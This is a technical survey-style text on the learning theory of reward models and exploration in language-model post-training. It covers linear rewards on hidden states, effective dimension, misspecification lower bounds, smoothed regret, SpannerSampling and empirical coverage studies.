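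### A linear layer on fixed features

A language model turns a prompt x and a response a into a vector of d numbers, the final hidden state h(x, a), which it normally uses to predict the next token. In the default design that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, the reward model takes the hidden state at the last token and computes

f(x, a) = ⟨w, h(x, a)⟩ + b.

Some reward models instead have several output layers or a gate that mixes them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing reward models, also supports these designs.

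A typical value of d is 4,096. When h is frozen, the earlier results for linear rewards apply. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound of d√T becomes informative after about 17 million rounds, for any number of prompts and responses. For a single prompt with 10^470 possible responses, the bound of order √(dT log K) becomes informative after about 4.4 million rounds. Either number is far too large for human raters but feasible for an automatic grader.

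*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses the tilted sampling problem for rewards with this structure. Its model covers a network in which training changes only the last layer. An earlier algorithm discussed in the paper needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards to come within ε of the best penalised reward, even if the base model almost never produces a good response. For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.7 billion rewards. The running time, however, does depend on how often the base model produces good responses.

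### Effective dimension

The bound d√T counts all d directions equally. If the features hardly vary in some direction and the weights are bounded, that direction hardly affects the reward and the learner can ignore it. The effective dimension counts the directions that matter after T observations,

d_eff = Σ_i Tλ_i / (1 + Tλ_i),

where λ_i is the variance of the features in the i-th principal direction. This version assumes noise of variance 1 and weights of order 1. A direction counts almost fully if Tλ_i is much larger than 1, and hardly at all if it is much smaller. Information gain is a close relative, which adds up log(1 + Tλ_i) instead.

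*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) replaces d with an effective dimension in a guarantee for language models that train on their own judgements. How much this helps depends on how fast the variances fall. For 4,096 features with a total variance of 1, the formula gives:

| Variance of the i-th direction | d_eff after 10,000 observations | d_eff after 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in all directions | 2,900 | 4,080 |
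| Proportional to 1/i | 1,700 | 4,000 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 120 | 1,100 |
| Halves with each direction | 13 | 19 |

Published measurements do not settle which row applies to reward features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the variances of last-token features follow a power law in two families of open models, OLMo and Pythia. During training, the features' effective rank grows by a factor of two to three after an initial collapse, and then the variance concentrates again. Later training on example answers or preferences spreads the variance out, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers concentrates it. A measurement on a base model may therefore not hold for a model trained from it.

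Some estimates of the features' dimension are very low. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) finds that 30 directions account for 40–90% of the variance in models with about 5,000 features. But its prompts came from six simple word tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, which probably limited how much the features varied. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that on Wikipedia text, the contributions of single layers of a Llama model are concentrated in roughly 500–800 of 4,096 dimensions. The final features combine the contributions of all layers, so they may occupy more.

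How variance is spread across directions also depends on the layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, which has 768 features, a single direction holds over 90% of the variance in several middle layers. After the final normalisation, just before the output layer, its share is 6%, and the second direction has 2.2%. If the i-th largest variance were proportional to 1/i, these shares would be 14% and 7%.

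High-variance directions are not necessarily useful, either. Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested models on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, after deleting parts of their features. OLMo-2-7B answered 97.0% of the questions correctly with all its features, 30.8% with only the 50 directions of highest variance, and 97.0% with those 50 removed. The information needed for the answers was in directions with little variance, which matter only if the output weights there are large. Allowing larger weights raises the effective dimension. In the formula, making the weights ten times as large has the same effect as making a hundred times as many observations, which is the difference between the two columns of the table.

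Finally, all these variances are averages over ordinary text or fixed sets of prompts, but a learner can choose unusual texts whose features point in directions that are rare in ordinary text.

### Low rank in a model's own predictions

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) looks for linear structure without using hidden states. It builds a table with one row for each beginning of a text and one column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. The entries are the model's logits, which are its log-probabilities up to a constant. If the table has rank d, then d numbers summarise each beginning, and the logits after every continuation are linear in those numbers.

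The table covers up to 10,000 beginnings and as many continuations, with 50 likely next tokens for each continuation. For OLMo-7b on Wikipedia text, its i-th singular value falls like i^(−0.536). When the decay exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any given accuracy, however large the table, whereas below 1/2, high accuracy requires a rank that grows in proportion to the table's size. The exponent for the smaller OLMo-1b is about 0.374 before training, so the low-rank structure comes from training.

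But 0.536 is barely above the threshold. If the power law continued indefinitely, capturing half of the table's total squared size would take a rank of about 8,600, and capturing 90% would take about 4 × 10^13. If the variances of the features fall like i^(−p), the information gain γ over typical actions grows like T^(1/p), and the kernel regret bound, which is of order γ√T, is sublinear only if p > 2. Variances are squared singular values, so p is about 1.07 here. A reward with this spectrum would be low-rank in the sense of Golowich and colleagues, but its kernel bound would be vacuous.

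Their other experiments are more encouraging for bandit learning, which requires rewards on some texts to determine rewards on others. They wrote a prompt's row as a linear combination of other prompts' rows, then generated a continuation using only the model's outputs on those other prompts. Over 50 target prompts and 15-token continuations, the result was closer to the model's true distribution than any baseline, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. This worked even when the other prompts were random shuffles of tokens.

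These results concern the model's own probabilities, not people's ratings. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, links these probabilities to a reward. The trained model π has an implicit reward of β log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)), where π_ref is the model before this training and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the log-probabilities of both models formed low-rank tables, the implicit reward would too, with rank at most the sum of their ranks. The implicit reward would then be easy to describe, but this would not show that people's actual preferences have low rank.

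### Exploring with hidden states

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tests whether hidden states can guide exploration in practice. Its method, RepExp, averages the last-layer hidden states over all tokens of a response and uses a random projection to compress the average to a vector φ of 512 numbers. It measures the response's novelty by φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ, where the matrix Σ records the features of the responses chosen so far. The same quantity appears in the eluder proof for linear rewards.

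In the simplest test, a model generates a large pool of answers to a question, and RepExp repeatedly picks the most novel one for a grader to check. The baseline picks answers from the pool at random. With Qwen-2.5-14B, RepExp improved the average number of checks before the first correct answer by over 50% on two sets of mathematics problems, a programming test and the number puzzle Game of 24. The gains were largest on hard questions. In a protein design test with a structure-prediction model as the grader, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7.

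The method depends on good features, and the weakest models gained nothing from it or got worse. The method also failed when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel without being more likely to be correct. Averaging the features over all tokens was more than twice as efficient as using only the last token, as a standard reward model does.

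They also added the novelty score to the reward as a bonus during reinforcement learning. The resulting Qwen-2.5-7B model solved as many 2024 AIME problems with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained without the bonus did with 256. The algorithm resets Σ for each batch, so the bonus rewards answers that differ from the others in their batch, not from everything the model has tried.

These experiments show that distances between hidden states help distinguish different solution attempts. They do not test whether the reward is linear in the hidden states, since the selection rule never fits a reward. The models also generated the pools, so RepExp could only find correct answers that were already in them.

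### A linear reward model of a non-linear judgement

Developers can design a reward model to be linear in the features, but they have to assume that human judgement is. If the goal were to maximize a frozen reward model's score, realizability would hold exactly, but developers could read off the weights w and would have nothing to explore. The regret bound is useful when the reward comes from outside the model, where no choice of architecture can ensure that it is linear.

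According to *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), linear layers on frozen features make strong reward models for image captions. The evidence for text is weaker. *OR Else* (2026) trains a small non-linear network on frozen features from a compressed Llama model with a billion parameters. The network correctly ranked only 60–61% of the 8,000 pairs it was trained on. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), a Llama model of the same size with all its weights fine-tuned correctly ranked 64–67% of new pairs from two other datasets. The datasets and methods differ, so the gap is only a hint that frozen features miss something.

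Accuracy figures also don't measure how far the truth is from linear, because raters disagree and even a perfect reward function would rank some pairs wrongly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses an example with three responses to show that pooling many raters can make the problem worse. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Whatever the features, any score function must give at least one of the preferred responses a score no higher than its rival's. For that pair, it predicts a win rate of at most 1/2 when the true rate is 2/3, so its error is at least 1/6.

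Dong, Yu and Poupart split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from features that fail to distinguish responses, and it shrinks as features become richer. The second comes from preference cycles, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. This part can grow as features become richer, because they expose more comparisons that no score can fit. On three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A preference model that allows cycles, such as the bilinear one, avoids the second part but has a larger eluder dimension.

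### What an error of 0.01 costs

Suppose that the true reward is within ε of some linear function on every action. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove that an algorithm can then achieve a regret of at most order

√(dT log(KT)) + ε√d · T log T.

For very large K, the first term becomes d√(T log T). The second term is new and grows linearly with T, so the average regret per round need not go to zero. With d = 4,096, an error of ε = 0.01 adds ε√d = 0.64 per round to the bound, before constants and the factor log T.

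The factor √d arises when the learner predicts rewards for actions it has not tried. By a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, the learner can spread its tries over the actions with a distribution ρ such that

φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(b) ≤ d for every action b, where G = Σ_a ρ(a) φ(a) φ(a)ᵀ.

If the true reward of each action a differs from the linear function by Δ_a, these deviations shift the least-squares prediction for b by

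Σ_a ρ(a) Δ_a φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(a).

Each |Δ_a| is at most ε, so by Jensen's inequality the sum is at most ε times the square root of φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(b), or ε√d. The sum can be this large because many small errors may all shift the prediction for b in the same direction.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some set of K feature vectors, every algorithm has a regret of at least

ε √((d − 1)/(8 log K)) · min(T, (K − 1)/2)

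for some reward within ε of linear. With ε = 0.01, d = 4,096 and two million actions, this is about 0.06 per round for the first million rounds. The proof hides a needle. In 4,096 dimensions, there is room for two million unit vectors with inner products of at most 0.17 between any two. Let the weights be 0.059 times one of these vectors. The linear reward is then 0.059 for that action and at most 0.01 in size for all others. If the true reward is 0.059 for that action and 0 for the rest, it is within 0.01 of linear, but no other action gives any hint of where the needle is.

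The upper and lower bounds match only up to constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal at these values. With log T included, the upper bound is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1. The theorems are therefore consistent with a worst-case regret well below 0.64 per round, but not below 0.06. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) lists several settings in which regret of order d√T + ε√d · T is the best possible, up to logarithms.

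How much accuracy the learner demands makes an enormous difference. For suitable features, even without noise, finding an action within δ of the best takes at least

(1/2) exp( (d − 1)ε²/(8δ²) )

tries. With ε = 0.01 and d = 4,096, this is 84 tries for δ = 0.1, about 390 million for δ = 0.05, and about 10^55 for δ = 0.02. In the other direction, about 35,000 well-chosen tries always suffice to come within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. That guarantee is empty for ε = 0.01, but for ε = 0.001 it gives 0.18.

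*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that regret can stay constant if ε is below Δ/√d, up to logarithms, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best and second-best actions. With 4,096 features and a gap of 0.1, ε would have to be below about 0.0016. Many responses to a prompt are nearly equally good, so the gap may be much smaller than 0.1.

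Changing prompts can mislead a learner even with two features. In an example from Lattimore and colleagues, the true weights are (1/2, −1/2). In the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one action available, whose features alternate between (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). An error of 0.01 flips the sign of each reward, so the learner estimates the weights as (−1/2, 1/2). In the second half, it chooses between an action with features (2, 1), whose reward is 1/2, and one with features (0, 0), whose reward is 0. If the run is long enough, a standard optimistic algorithm is confident in its wrong estimate and always takes the second action, which gives it no information about the weights. It therefore loses 1/2 in every remaining round. An algorithm that knows ε can avoid this by widening its margins.

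### Searching for the errors

The same error of ε does less damage in supervised learning. If the training and test examples come from the same distribution, the average squared error of a linear fit after n examples is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d multiplying ε². A bandit learner changes the distribution by moving towards responses with high predicted rewards, which include those that the fit overrates.

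Even errors without a pattern have some effect. If a million responses are equally good and the fit errs independently on each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the response with the highest predicted reward will typically be overrated by about 0.05. Patterned errors can be worse, even if they affect only one action. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows that any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, on every linear problem has linear regret on some problem in which only one action departs from the linear model. To do well on linear problems, such an algorithm must stop trying actions that look bad, and one of those can be the action that departs from the model.

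Trained reward models show a similar gap between average accuracy and usefulness for search. Dong, Yu and Poupart cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues that measured how a reward model's scores diverge from the true reward as optimisation against the model gets stronger. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, reward models that ranked more test pairs correctly were not always better at picking the best of N captions. Retraining on captions from the model being optimised, with checked labels, improved selection but lowered accuracy on the standard benchmark. A bandit learner also collects rewards on the responses it currently favours, so it can correct some of these errors. The lower bound limits how much this can help, because a linear fit cannot represent the correction.

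### When training changes the features

Many developers train the features instead of freezing them. *CRISP* (2026), for example, adds a linear layer to Qwen3 models and trains all the weights. The score is still linear in the final features, but those features depend on the data, so F is the class of functions that a deep network can compute. The only general lower bounds for this class are exponential, like the one that Li and colleagues prove for a single ReLU neuron. Freezing the features does not avoid this problem if the layers on top are non-linear. The small network in *OR Else* has 512 ReLU units on 2,048 frozen features, so it can produce narrow peaks wherever responses have suitable feature vectors.

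One way to avoid this is to fine-tune the features on existing comparisons, freeze them, and explore with only the linear layer. The class is then linear again, but we still need to know how large ε is for the new features.

A second reply is that fine-tuning may change a pretrained network so little that it behaves like a kernel method. For weights θ near the pretrained weights θ_0,

f_θ(x, a) ≈ f_{θ_0}(x, a) + ⟨∇f_{θ_0}(x, a), θ − θ_0⟩,

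where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ − θ_0, with one feature per weight. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi cite a 2023 paper by Malladi and colleagues as some evidence that fine-tuning works in this regime. But a network with a billion weights has a billion such features, and d² is then 10^18. The reply needs a small effective dimension for the gradients, and measurements on hidden states do not provide one.

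The linear approximation must also be accurate. If the reward function is smooth near θ_0 and the weights move only a short distance, the error is of second order in that distance. Let ε be the largest error over all responses. The network is then a linear model misspecified by up to ε, and the resulting loss in reward is again up to order ε√d. For a billion features, √d is about 32,000, so even an error of 0.0001 could matter. If an effective dimension of 1,000 could replace d, the factor would be only 32. Smoothness therefore rules out the tall, narrow peaks that make the eluder dimension exponential, but low peaks of height ε√d may remain.

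The third reply is that worst-case features may not resemble those of real text. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) cites earlier work that assumes only a small average error and obtains tighter regret bounds. The average has to include the actions the learner comes to favour, so a small error on a fixed test set is not enough.

Lattimore and colleagues suggest a more direct check that uses the actual feature vectors. It considers all linear functions of the features whose absolute value is at most 1 on q tested responses. Let Λ be the largest absolute value that any of these functions reaches on any other response, when the q responses are chosen to make this maximum as small as possible. Without noise, q tries are enough to estimate every reward to within about ε(1 + 2Λ), and no method can guarantee better than ε(1 + Λ). If Λ were 3, an error of ε = 0.01 would grow to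 at most about 0.07, however many features there were.

For a given test set and a finite pool of responses, linear programming can compute this largest size, which is an upper bound on Λ for the pool. Researchers could measure it on the hidden states of a real reward model. They would still need ε, which requires knowing the true reward on the responses where the linear fit is worst.

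## Comparing only with outputs a base model already produces

Most of the bounds so far compare the learner with the best action, so the rewards need enough structure for the learner to find it. The rewards can be unrestricted if the learner only has to match policies that stay close to a base model. The DEC is then bounded for every class F, including needles and deep networks.

### Smoothed regret

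Fix a prompt, let π_ref(a) be the probability that the base model gives to response a, and choose a number h between 0 and 1. We allow a policy Q if Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/h for every response a. Smoothed regret compares the learner with the best allowed policy:

Regret_h(T) = Σ_t [ max_Q E_{a∼Q} [f⋆(a)] − f⋆(a_t) ].

The best allowed policy samples responses from the base model and keeps only the fraction h with the highest reward. With h = 0.01, the learner competes with the average reward of the top 1% of the base model's responses.

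The comparison depends on the total probability of the good responses, not the probability of any one of them. If correct answers together make up a fraction h of the base model's output, a policy that samples only from them is allowed in the comparison. This matters for text because a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about 10^(−30).

*Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (Zhu and Mineiro, 2022) introduced this benchmark. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) had already replaced each action with a distribution over actions, but it spread each action out in a fixed way. Zhu and Mineiro let the learner's competitor choose any distribution within the limit, separately for each prompt.

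If the base model gives probability at least h to responses whose reward is within Δ of the best, ordinary regret exceeds smoothed regret by at most ΔT. This assumption is the hitting-probability condition for learnability, with the base model as the sampling distribution.

### A DEC bound for any reward class

In the game that defines the DEC, the adversary now chooses an allowed policy Q as well as the true function f. The value is

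min_p max_{f,Q} { E_{a∼Q} [f(a)] − E_{a∼p} [f(a)] − γ E_{a∼p} [(f(a) − f̂(a))²] }.

We can bound it in four steps.

1. Fix p and Q, and suppose that f differs from the estimate f̂ by g(a) on action a. This difference adds (Q(a) − p(a)) g(a) − γ p(a) g(a)² to the value, which is at most (Q(a) − p(a))² / (4γ p(a)) for any g. The total over all actions is (1/(4γ)) (Σ_a Q(a)²/p(a) − 1).
2. Since Q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/h, the value is at most E_{a∼Q} [ f̂(a) + π_ref(a)/(4γh p(a)) ] − E_{a∼p} [f̂(a)] − 1/(4γ).
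3. The learner chooses p so that the expression in the first bracket equals the same number c for every action. This gives p(a) = π_ref(a) / (4γh (c − f̂(a))), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Under this p, the average of c − f̂(a) is 1/(4γh), so the value is at most (1/h − 1)/(4γ).

The argument does not use the class F. The distribution p is inverse gap weighting, with the base model's probabilities as weights. If the base model is uniform over K actions and h = 1/K, the bound becomes (K − 1)/(4γ), as found earlier for K unrelated actions, so 1/h acts as an effective number of actions.

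Zhu and Mineiro prove a bound of 1/(2hγ) in this notation, using a p that is easier to sample from. The learner draws one response a from the base model and keeps it with probability 1/(1 + 4γh (f̂(â) − f̂(a))), where â is the response with the highest estimated reward. Otherwise it outputs â. This takes one draw regardless of the number of responses, but the learner also needs â, which Zhu and Mineiro assume the prediction method can supply. For a neural reward model over texts, finding â is a hard search problem.

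Inserting the bound into the regret guarantee for E2D and choosing the best γ gives

Regret_h(T) ≤ √( T · Est / h ),

where Est is of order log |F| for a finite class. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve the order √(T/h), because for a uniform base model and h = 1/K smoothed regret is the same as ordinary regret with K actions.

Zhu and Mineiro tested their method on 10,025 captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest. The reward was each caption's average rating, and the method did not see the captions' wording. Since 54 captions tied for the best rating, the effective number of actions was about 186. Over 100,000 rounds, the method did as well as the best earlier algorithm for problems with many equally good actions.

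### A one-in-a-million answer

Suppose a correct answer has reward 1, everything else has reward 0, and h is one in a million. If the base model answers correctly once in a million attempts, the policy that always answers correctly is just within the limit. The learner then has to match a success rate of 100%, so smoothed regret equals ordinary regret.

If the base model answers correctly once in ten million attempts, the best allowed policy succeeds 10% of the time. If the base model answers correctly once in a billion attempts, that policy succeeds 0.1% of the time. A learner that never finds the answer then has a smoothed regret of only 0.001 per round, although its ordinary regret is 1 per round. The guarantee weakens as answers become rarer than h, and for very rare answers, a learner that always fails satisfies it.

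Even for answers within the limit, the guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. For the ten-step reasoning chains with ten options per step, log |F| is 23, so the bound becomes informative after 23 million rounds and guarantees an average regret of 0.1 after 2.3 billion. If log |F| is 1.1 × 10^10, the earlier upper limit for a billion-parameter network, the bound becomes informative only after about 10^16 rounds. With the weaker benchmark, the part of the bound due to exploration no longer depends on the number of texts, but the part due to estimation is as large as before.

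On a single prompt, the learner could find the answer by sampling from the base model, which would take a million attempts on average. The class F helps when prompts change, because the regret bound still holds if the prompt is new in every round.

A smaller h includes rarer answers but raises the regret bound. Developers may not know in advance which h is best, so Zhu and Mineiro run about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, with h = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and learn which copy to follow. The combined algorithm has a regret bound for every h at once, but if we tune it for one value, its bound for smaller values grows in proportion to 1/h instead of 1/√h.

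An algorithm can also have low smoothed regret without using structure that would make a rare answer easy to find. Zhu and Mineiro give an example with linear rewards in which the best action's feature vector is orthogonal to all the others. A linear bandit algorithm tries that action because no other action reveals its reward. If the base model almost never produces that action, an algorithm can have low smoothed regret without ever trying it.

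### Few rewards but many samples

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster and colleagues study the tilted sampling problem with linear rewards. Their linear softmax policies have the form

π_θ(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η⟨θ, φ(a)⟩),

and the learner competes with the best of them, π⋆. For rewards between 0 and 1, π⋆ is also an allowed policy at h = e^(−η), because it raises a response's probability by at most a factor of e^η.

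The KL penalty, whose weight is 1/η, weakens the benchmark in a similar way to h. If the base model gives the correct answer one time in a million, the target policy with η = 10 gives it only 2.2% of the time. Reaching 50% would require η of about 13.8.

The relevant measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the two policies,

C = max_a π⋆(a)/π_ref(a).

A method that samples from its current policy and waits for good responses to appear can need on the order of C rewards. A learner that explores actively needs only about d²/ε² rewards, regardless of C, but Foster and colleagues prove that its computation must still depend on C. They measure computation by the number of responses the learner draws from the model, including those it never sends to the grader, and assume that it learns a response's features only by drawing it.

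The proof hides one response. It has feature vector θ⋆ and reward 1, while every other response has zero features and zero reward. A learner that could see all the features would pick the right response immediately. Without them, it has to draw responses until the hidden one appears. Sampling from π_θ instead of the base model helps only if θ already points largely towards θ⋆, and a random guess in d dimensions almost never does. The learner therefore has to try a constant fraction of all responses on the grader or draw at least on the order of

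min{ e^(d/(2η²)), e^(η/2), C }

responses from the model.

This lower bound is modest at realistic model sizes. With d = 4,096, the first two terms limit it to about 3,000 draws, ignoring constants, and d would have to be about 21,000 for the bound to reach a million. The theorem proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable, but not that every rare answer in a model of this size is infeasible to find.

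### SpannerSampling

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, needs few rewards and a number of draws that is polynomial in C. It works in two phases:

1. For each of many prompts, the learner draws pairs of responses from the base model and compares their features. It asks for rewards only if the difference between the two feature vectors points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. By the determinant argument for linear rewards, this can happen only a limited number of times, however many pairs the learner draws. The selected pairs are the "spanner".
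2. The learner repeatedly fits θ to all the rewards so far, samples a new response from a policy that favours high estimated rewards, and observes its reward. Where the spanner does not cover the difference between two responses, the policy treats their rewards as equal.

The rule for uncovered directions limits how many responses the learner must draw from the base model. Without it, a wrong estimate of θ could give high scores to texts that the base model produces far less often than the texts π⋆ favours. With the rule, the learner can draw from the base model and accept each response with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. About C draws usually produce one accepted response.

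For ε ≤ 1/η, SpannerSampling needs on the order of ηd²/ε rewards and Cη²(ηd²/ε)² draws, ignoring logarithms. With 100 features, η = 10, ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000, this is about a million rewards and 10^17 draws. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial factors can be reduced. The finished policy also needs about C draws for every response, so poor coverage still increases the number of draws after training.

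Changing only the training objective does not avoid these extra draws. Foster and colleagues show that, under a standard hardness assumption, no algorithm that explores only with linear softmax policies can be efficient in both rewards and running time, even if coverage is good. Variants of DPO with an exploration bonus explore this way. In the construction, finding a θ whose policy produces informative responses amounts to satisfying a large share of the clauses in a logical formula.

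They expect their results to extend to classes with bounded eluder dimension, but do not know how to treat realistic classes such as transformers.

### Coverage one token at a time

As with the reasoning chains, small gaps in coverage at each token multiply over a whole response. Suppose the target policy always writes one particular 20-token answer, and the base model gives each correct token probability 1/2 when the previous ones are correct. The ratio between the two policies is only 2 at each token, but C is about a million.

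MTSS, a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling, depends on this token-level ratio instead of C. It fits a policy for the last token first and then works backwards. It collects informative beginnings of responses and returns to them to sample different continuations. The number of draws is polynomial in the token-level ratio, d, the response length and 1/ε. Foster and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept because the polynomial is much worse than SpannerSampling's.

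The algorithm still observes rewards only for whole responses, so to learn about single tokens it must also assume that the best policy is a linear softmax policy at every token. This requires the future value of an unfinished response to be linear in its features, up to a shift that is the same for every next token. Linear rewards for whole responses do not guarantee this. If any of the 10^10 ten-step chains could be the correct one, the assumption would require at least nine billion features, so token-level coverage alone does not make the correct one easy to find.

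Being able to return to an unfinished response can also reduce the number of samples a learner needs. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies a base model that slightly favours the correct token as long as all previous tokens are correct, and chooses uniformly after any mistake. If there are 50 steps with two options each, and the model favours the correct option with probability 0.6, a learner that always starts from the beginning needs about 25 billion samples to identify the last step reliably. Seeing the model's probabilities for every token it samples does not help, because the learner still has to reach the last step without a mistake. A learner that can return to a chosen point finds the whole correct sequence with 99% probability in about 21,300 samples.

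Anyone with a model's weights can restart it from any point. In Rege's example, the base model already contains hints about every correct step. Restarting makes those hints easier to find, but it cannot replace them if they are missing.

### Rare answers in training

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that pretraining a model to predict the next token implicitly favours good coverage, and that coverage can generalise faster than the prediction loss. These results concern responses like those in the training data, so they are less reassuring about good answers that people rarely write.

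Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much coverage ordinary training needs. They rewarded models for writing one particular film quote and measured how often each model produced it before and after training:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
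| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A starting probability of 0.31% is about one success in 320 attempts, so under smoothed regret the problem is like one with 320 actions. The model barely improved, even though a problem of that size should be manageable. Coverage that is enough for a theoretical algorithm may therefore be far too little for the training methods in use. The models also differ in size, so coverage may not explain all the differences between them.

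Partial credit helped much more. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for getting closer to the quote, its success rate rose to nearly 50%. On one AIME problem, rewarding the final answer raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%, while giving credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Each partial success makes the next one more likely, so the model can move in stages towards responses it rarely produced at first. But designing those rewards required knowing the solution. After the researchers trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it never gave that answer under either reward, though it relearned some of the intermediate steps.

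Training can also narrow what a model produces. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) counts different solution openings (the first 300 characters) and reports an average of 15.6 for the base model and 3.2 after reinforcement learning. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that a trained model's advantage over its base model on a single attempt can disappear when both get many attempts. A developer who uses the trained model as the base for another round may therefore start with worse coverage of unusual solutions than the original model had.
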